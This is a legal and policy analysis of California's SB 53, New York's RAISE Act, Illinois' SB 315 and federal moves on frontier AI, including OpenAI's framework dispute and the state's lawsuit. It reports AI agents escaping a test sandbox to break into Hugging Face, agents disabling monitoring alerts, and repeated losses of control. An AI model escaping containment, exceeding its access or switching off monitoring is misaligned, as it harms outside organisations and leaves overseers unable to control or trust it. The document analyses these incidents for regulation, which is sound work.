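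Anthropic made a pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped it in February 2026. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but that duty did not apply here if the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't Anthropic's framework under the law. When Anthropic released its compliance framework, it said SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law can do that for commitments in the compliance framework, but a company could still quietly drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

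The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is also binding, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content and the policy seems to fit that definition. Anthropic could answer that the law only requires a company to follow the framework it published in order to comply, and that a company free to write its own framework is also free to choose which document that is. Anthropic probably has the better argument, because companies would publish fewer safety plans if every published plan became binding.

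OpenAI has a compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. But in the first dispute over SB 53, both sides argued about the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI publicly defended itself by saying it had followed that document, rather than by denying that it had legal force, so in that dispute the company's own policy served as the binding rule.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

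OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models in this category, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these misalignment safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which had been a violation of state law since January.

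OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the safety report it released with the model that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for a long time. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It relied on proxy evaluations, which test related skills instead of the ability itself, and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

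Critics rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework and its evidence that the model lacked autonomy. Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53. After reading the documents, he wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". In his view, OpenAI was blaming the wording to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. His group argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

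A company might sensibly reserve these safeguards, as OpenAI's reading does, for models that can both hack and work alone for long periods, because a model that can only hack has fewer opportunities to do damage on its own. But OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so its reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability that it cannot reliably detect. OpenAI left the safeguards out when its tests found no sign of that ability, whereas a more cautious company would have kept them until it had a better test.

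### A company that interprets its own rule

Normally a legislature writes a rule, a company interprets it, and a court settles any dispute. In this case OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests for whether it applied, and had its own experts judge the results. A court could still overrule the company, but only if the Attorney General sued. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute does not seem to have reached a court.

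SB 53 would give a judge little help in deciding this dispute, because it requires courts to interpret the statute liberally but has no rule for interpreting a company's framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and that would be a sensible approach here too. The company could have written the sentence clearly, and simply accepting its explanation would reward it for being unclear. OpenAI could object that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear at the time. That objection would be serious if the state had written the rule, but it is much weaker because OpenAI wrote it.

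SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if OpenAI sincerely and reasonably read its framework the way it says it did. The exception would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but not a clarification. OpenAI put its explanation in a report on a single model and presented it as a clarification. If the Midas Project is right about the original wording, however, OpenAI loosened the rule by adding a second condition that must be met before the safeguards apply. A company could do this every time it has a model ready for release, and the duty to justify changes would then bind only companies that acknowledge making them.

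No California official has the job of reviewing and approving frameworks. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, an official would have read the sentence before approving the framework and could have asked which models it covered. Officials would miss some ambiguities but settle others before a particular release depended on the answer.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting duty

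In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline shortens to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the last column of the table below applies each to the breach.

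| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, materialises and causes harm | No reported harm near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
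| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

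*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is most likely because nobody was hurt. Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or an injury, and a third, catastrophic harm, requires far more damage than anyone has reported. A model can therefore escape its developer's control and attack another company without meeting the criteria for any of these three.

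That leaves deception of the developer. KQED reported in July that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. The exclusion makes sense for such tests, since every successful one would otherwise produce an incident report. But OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and KQED itself notes that nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

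Even so, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking through a barrier is not obviously deception, although hiding the escape from the people watching would be. Whether the risk was materially greater is a matter of judgment. So the state's conclusion is defensible, but the absence of injuries supports it better than the exclusion for evaluations does.

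The bigger problem is SB 53's reporting threshold, which lets developers decide whether to report most failures that could have been much worse. A regulator needs to know about those failures to prevent catastrophes. The European Code, by contrast, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in its own right. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed containment failures. California has no way to tell whether the others have had none or have not disclosed them.

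A lower threshold would not necessarily inform the public, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. Officials can share the reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. There are good reasons not to publish the details of an unrepaired weakness, but the exemption also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company reported an incident at all.

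### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state had begun investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta now calls "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

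The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted the safeguards it puts on released models during training and experiments. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI was assuring the public that it strictly controlled these tests.

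The state makes two legal claims, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises:

- **Unfair competition:** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
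- **Public nuisance:** a public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users at risk, and that its benefits to society do not justify the danger.

The other incidents in the complaint matter because the nuisance claim depends on showing that the danger is continuing. According to the state, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

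California apparently learned this figure by questioning OpenAI after a public scandal, not from routine incident reports under SB 53. A lower reporting threshold might have revealed a pattern before July. Eighty reports from one of the largest developers would be a manageable number, though defenders of the high threshold might argue that a lower one would overwhelm officials with trivial cases.

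One disclosure in the complaint comes closer to a reportable incident than the Hugging Face breach does. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still need to show deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not an injury.

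Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the state, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK mentions one in October. Both may be right, since Bonta refers to subpoenas in the plural.

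OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told reporters that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. He also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

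The complaint about being singled out is partly fair. While disclosure remains mostly voluntary, a company that admits its failures gives prosecutors evidence that a silent rival withholds. That could discourage other companies from disclosing their own failures, which is a good argument for making everyone report. Other companies may well have the same problem, but the state could still be right that OpenAI's statements about its own testing were misleading.

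No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute but not SB 53, and neither of the state's two claims is brought directly under SB 53. The law could still play a part, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a breach of the central duty in SB 53.

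The older laws offer better remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. In this suit, the state is using them to ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, return money or property acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The fines themselves are much smaller. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Suppose a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants. The total would be:

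80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI could easily afford that. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted every customer a misleading statement reached, but the court orders are still probably the more serious threat.

The older laws also avoid the difficulty that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex. To win an SB 53 case against a company for violating its framework, the state must prove what the framework required and that the company did not do it. OpenAI would again have defended its own interpretation of a framework it had written. In a nuisance case, a judge decides whether the conduct unreasonably endangers the public, and OpenAI's framework does not determine the answer.

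The California Legislature seems to have expected other law to play this role. The opening findings of SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), state the aim of creating more transparency but add that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law contains no general duty of care, and Bonta is in effect asking a court to supply one through nuisance law.

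He might not succeed. Nuisance is a broad and uncertain doctrine, and OpenAI can argue that testing a model's most dangerous abilities is valuable safety work, since a developer that never tests them won't know what it is releasing. The state would have to persuade the court that OpenAI could have run the same tests much more safely. A clear breach of a company's framework would be easier to prove, but only if the company had written a precise one.

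The unfair-competition claim also shows that a company's promises had some legal force before SB 53. California can sue a company that misleads the public about its safety practices, even if no AI statute required the company to describe them. On its own, that rule encourages companies to say as little as possible. SB 53 makes that harder by requiring large developers to publish a framework and to report on each new frontier model. Those documents give prosecutors more statements to check for deception, so the two laws work together better than the choice of claims might suggest.

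In the most serious safety incident of the law's first year, SB 53 did not require a report and did not provide the main grounds for the state's lawsuit. But one complaint is not enough to conclude that the law is useless. Prosecutors choose the claims with the best remedies and the best chance of success, and the state could seek to add an SB 53 claim later.

### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener wanted to change

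OpenAI had asked for a stronger law three months before the state sued it. In a LinkedIn post on August 21, its global affairs team wrote that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This reversed the company's earlier position. OpenAI was not on the Assembly committee's list of opponents in 2025, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against the bill, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) also says the company opposed it.

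OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Both proposals address failures in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation and the company did not notice for days.

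The proposals would also change what kind of law SB 53 is. The law now requires a developer to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use and to follow that description. OpenAI's proposal would require every developer the law covers to carry out monitoring, even if the developer's framework didn't promise any. Legislators would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough, because otherwise each company could set its own standard for that too.

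Monitoring alone would not close the reporting gap. A developer could detect an escape within minutes and still have no duty to tell California if nobody was hurt and the escape did not otherwise meet the definition of a critical safety incident. To learn about such cases, the state would also have to broaden that definition, for example to include any loss of control in which a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission.

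OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing responsible a month after the attack. It had also begun to strengthen its own safeguards, which it said had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has already adopted such measures gains if its rivals have to adopt them too, a point made by an industry executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. This motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, because if the safeguards are worth having, a law that applies to every large developer removes the advantage of going without them.

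Senator Wiener's public view of SB 53 changed over the summer. In July, after the Hugging Face breach became public, he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. He said he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that was both "meaningful and impactful" and acceptable to the governor, but that the work was not finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

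SB 1047 would have covered more of OpenAI's testing, because its duties, including the duty to take reasonable measures against critical harm, applied before training began. It would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, as he is now trying to do under nuisance law. Nobody can know whether those duties would have prevented the breach. They were aimed mainly at catastrophic harm, and OpenAI might have argued that its isolated test environment was a reasonable measure. But the law would at least have let the state challenge the quality of the safeguards directly.

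Newsom's administration has since moved some way in that direction. On November 18, two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. If legislators adopt state-written standards, officials will be able to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough as well as whether it followed its own plan.

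## What New York, Illinois and the federal government did next

By the time California sued OpenAI, New York and Illinois had passed their own frontier AI laws. Both copied SB 53's ten subjects for a safety framework and its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York added a state office that can write regulations, and Illinois added an annual audit. Neither state gave an official the power to reject a framework as too weak, although New York's original bill would have limited what a company could release.

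### New York's bill and the governor's changes

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the act prohibited developers from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. On this description, the ban depended partly on the company's own judgment. A company might therefore have avoided the ban by playing down its test results, though it could not have removed the ban by rewriting its framework.

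The bill also set high penalties, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. An early version required outside evaluation of models and protected whistleblowers. CSIS reports that the evaluation requirement met fierce opposition, and neither provision survived.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in the new year. She wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the deal replaced much of the bill's text with text from California's law. Hochul signed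 the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The amended law puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as SB 53 does. The deal also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Hochul's complaint about specificity explains only some of these changes. California's ten subjects give a company a clearer idea of what to write, and matching definitions make it easier to comply in both states. But legislators could have made the ban more specific without dropping it, and lowering the fines didn't make the law clearer. Within fifteen months, Newsom had vetoed and Hochul had negotiated away limits on dangerous releases that their legislatures had approved.

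### What still sets New York apart

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California's legislators had removed a similar phrase from SB 53. A one-page framework that leaves everything to senior staff's discretion might be legal in California but would be much harder to defend in New York. Because companies must publish their frameworks, people elsewhere will also be able to read the detail companies write for New York.

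A developer must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face probably would not have had to be reported there either.

The biggest difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must share the office's costs and file a statement with it that names their main owners. A company that fails to file can owe a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office must also agree to any change in the three-month schedule for reports on internal risk, whereas developers in California can change the schedule themselves.

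The office can also adopt regulations to implement the law. It may consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It could probably define what the phrase "in detail" requires. It probably could not set a maximum level of risk, because the powers listed in the law concern information and the Legislature had just agreed to drop a limit on releases.

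New York also lacks California's whistleblower protections. CSIS calls their absence from the final RAISE Act a missed opportunity. An office that depends on company reports would benefit if the companies' employees could safely say when a report is false.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework.

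### How the Illinois audit works

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027, but companies don't need a framework or an audit until 2028.

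SB 315 combines California's wording on frameworks with New York's penalties. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS lists the deadline as 15 days, which doesn't match the enacted text.

The annual audit is the new part. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor tests compliance with the section that contains most of the company's duties. In practice, this means asking whether the company has:

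- published a framework that covers the ten subjects;
- followed that framework;
- reviewed it every year, and published and justified any material change within 30 days;
- included the required information in its transparency reports and its summaries of internal risk;
- avoided false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its own compliance.

The auditor reports any material departure from these requirements, explains the reasons for it, and may recommend improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough authority. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not find out, for example, who at Google DeepMind can halt a release, but an auditor with access to internal documents should be able to.

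The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets that a rival or a foreign government might want, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later what a document contained.

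Only the company is certain to have the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact what it shows them. National Law Review reports that the state gets full copies, which doesn't match the Act's text. The Act does exempt any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit.

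### Why OpenAI supported the law

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, OpenAI had opposed similar bills but described this one as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard. Mondaq quotes OpenAI as calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet the requirements of all three states.

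OpenAI's stated reason is credible, because a company that sells the same model everywhere benefits when states adopt similar rules. The audit also restricts OpenAI only slightly, since the auditor will judge it mainly against promises OpenAI wrote itself. The endorsement suggests that OpenAI expected the audits to be tolerable, but it doesn't show that the law is weak.

### Whether an audit can find a weak framework

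An Illinois audit, which has no equivalent in California, would work well against a company that broke a clear promise. For example, if a company's framework requires outside testers to finish their work before a release, the auditor can check the dates.

An auditor could do much less about a company that raised a risk threshold just before releasing a model that had crossed it. The auditor would check that the company published the change and a justification on time, but would have no authority to decide that the old threshold was better. A vague framework that leaves every decision to senior staff could also pass the audit, because the auditor may find that senior staff did make those decisions. Unlike the July 2025 draft of SB 53, Illinois law doesn't expressly require auditors to report passages too unclear to judge, although a conscientious auditor could raise the problem when describing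 the company's controls.

A framework can also be clear but too lax. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards only for a model that can plan and carry out a major cyberattack entirely on its own. If the company tests its next model carefully, finds that it still needs a little human help, and releases it without the safeguards, the auditor would conclude that the company had fully complied.

The audit can therefore find that a company broke its commitments, but it is badly suited to judging whether those commitments were adequate. Even the auditor's recommendations concern how the company can improve its compliance, and readers could mistake a clean report for evidence that the model is safe. Still, published audits of several companies would make their frameworks easier to compare, and a company might not want to be the one whose commitments were too vague to test.

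Audits could also help with disputes over wording, like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under Illinois law, an outside auditor with access to internal records would have to decide whether the company's interpretation of its framework was reasonable. But because the audit is annual, the decision might come months after the model's release.

### California's private verifiers and registered auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert verifiers, and AB 1405 regulates auditors more generally. Neither bill requires an AI company to hire a verifier or an auditor.

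Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an "independent verification organization". By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its criteria and set up an application process. Recognition works as follows:

1. The applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
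2. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it will assess.
3. A designated verifier reports every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance.
4. The agency can suspend or end the designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

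An AI company can pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result of the assessment. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The industry therefore has a say in the standards for its own verifiers, though the agency makes the final decision.

These verifiers are experts in assessing how dangerous a system is, so unlike an Illinois auditor, they could conclude that a model is unsafe even if its developer followed its framework. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version of the bill included more public control. A new state commission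 would have published both minimum and more advanced safety standards for auditors to use, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

A verifier's approval has limited legal effect. Suppose a hospital sues a developer after an AI agent disables its computers, and the developer shows that it had passed an audit under a standard identified through SB 813. The law makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can treat it as evidence of care but still find the developer liable. The law also does not make a company liable merely for failing to meet one of these standards. This seems sensible, because complete protection from lawsuits would in effect have let a private verifier decide whether an injured person could recover anything.

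AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill also sets fees, disclosure requirements and rules on independence, and lets the public report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration seems to show that an auditor has accepted these rules, while designation under SB 813 is supposed to show expertise.

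One of the independence rules in AB 1405 became weaker during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer could still have a reason to audit it leniently.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them. This sequence makes some sense because the Assembly committee worried in 2025 that there were too few qualified auditors. Senator Wiener said in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

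### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress could preempt, or override, state laws by passing a statute, but it had already dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill.

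In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would replace state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration cited the RAISE Act as an example of "woke" state legislation, and that two earlier attempts at preemption failed. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no rules while telling states not to act. He also said SB 53 would make a good national standard.

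The order did not deter New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen, an Illinois sponsor, dismissed Trump's threat while SB 315 awaited Pritzker's signature, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The administration also became less confident that AI companies could be left alone. CSIS traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then discussed an order requiring models with major security implications to be "proven safe" before release. Trump's June order only set up voluntary testing. But that same month the government, while opposing general rules written by states, used an export control directive to block foreign citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

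Members of Congress have proposed two quite different laws, both introduced on July 23, 2026 and both with sponsors from the two main parties. National Law Review describes them:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of critical incidents within 24 hours. It would also set a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules.
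- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system was capable of catastrophic harm.

The Kill Switch Act would bring back an idea from California's vetoed SB 1047 and give the final decision to a public official. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the existing state laws and could extend audits nationwide, but a uniform standard could end New York's power to add requirements by regulation. Whether that is a good trade depends on who sets the standard auditors apply.

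New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with federal rules in place of some or all of their own. New York can let a company follow an equivalent federal system for incident reports if the state gets copies. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules include audits at least as strict as its own. Each state chooses whether to accept the federal rules under these clauses, whereas a federal preemption law would not need the states' agreement.

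### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, September 2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

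The 2023 White House commitments mainly concerned what companies would do with their models, whereas the reported terms of the 2026 accord concern how companies supervise themselves. In 2023 nobody specified who would hold the companies to their promises, and the accord's external auditor fills that gap. But an auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. If that standard is only the company's own controls, the accord will have the same weakness as the Illinois audit and will lack the legal penalty that Illinois has.

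Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Nvidia, which signed with the second group. The accord added xAI, which had not signed them. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six.

Biden's White House treated its commitments as a step toward law, while Trump's accord looks more like a substitute for regulation. On the day of the 2026 signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). A company that lies about keeping the accord could still face a claim under ordinary consumer protection law, as OpenAI now does in California.

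### The lawmakers' call for an industry pact

Wiener had also asked the companies for a voluntary agreement, together with Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law. On September 4, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that the leading developers would negotiate together and outside parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not want it to replace government action. They wrote that AI progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action" and urged the companies to establish the framework immediately.

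The dates support their concern. Frontier developers release new models every few months, but the RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after the New York Legislature approved it, and the Illinois audits don't begin until almost eighteen months after Pritzker signed them into law. California's registry of auditors may not open until 2029.

Legislation is not always that slow, however. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, well before the breach. But its reporting threshold, which the other two states copied, was too high to cover the incident. The three authors are right that lawmaking is slow, but passing these laws faster would not have helped in the case that alarmed them.

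The three legislators who had done most to turn earlier promises into law proposed a verified pact. It could ease each developer's fear of slowing down alone, which none of the three laws addresses. But it would be a return to self-regulation, because the companies would write the terms, could leave when the pact became expensive, and would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

### The three state laws compared

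The answers below concern each company's safety framework, which is the document that all three laws make binding.

| Question | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | The company, on ten subjects | The company, "in detail", on the same ten subjects | The company, on the same ten subjects |
| Who approves it? | Nobody | Nobody, though a state office could require companies to submit it | Nobody |
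| Who can change it? | The company, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | The company, on the same terms; the state office can add reporting duties | The company, on the same terms as in California |
| Who checks compliance? | The Attorney General, without routine inspections; companies may choose to hire a verifier | The state office reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue | An auditor whom the company hires, every year from 2028; officials get a redacted report |
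| What happens after a breach? | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | The same maximums as in New York |

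## Whether these laws hand lawmaking power to private firms

SB 53 and the European Code both rely on text that private parties wrote or helped to write, but courts would probably uphold them. A company's safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the Commission decides whether a company has broken the AI Act. The legal risk would be greater if a state made one developer follow rules its competitors had agreed on, or if the Commission punished a company merely for departing from the Code. Judges decide only whether a legislature may share its power in a particular way, not whether the laws are wise or the resulting safety limits are strict enough.

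### The American cases on private rulemaking

Under American law, when Congress gives power to a public agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and boundaries for the agency's authority. A separate rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, bars the government from letting private parties govern other people.

Both concerns arose over the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let trade associations draw up codes of "fair competition". Before approving a code, the President had to find that the association was truly representative and did not unfairly restrict membership. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the codes bound firms that had opposed them as well as those that had agreed, and that breaking one was a crime. Prosecutors charged the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, with violating the Live Poultry Code.

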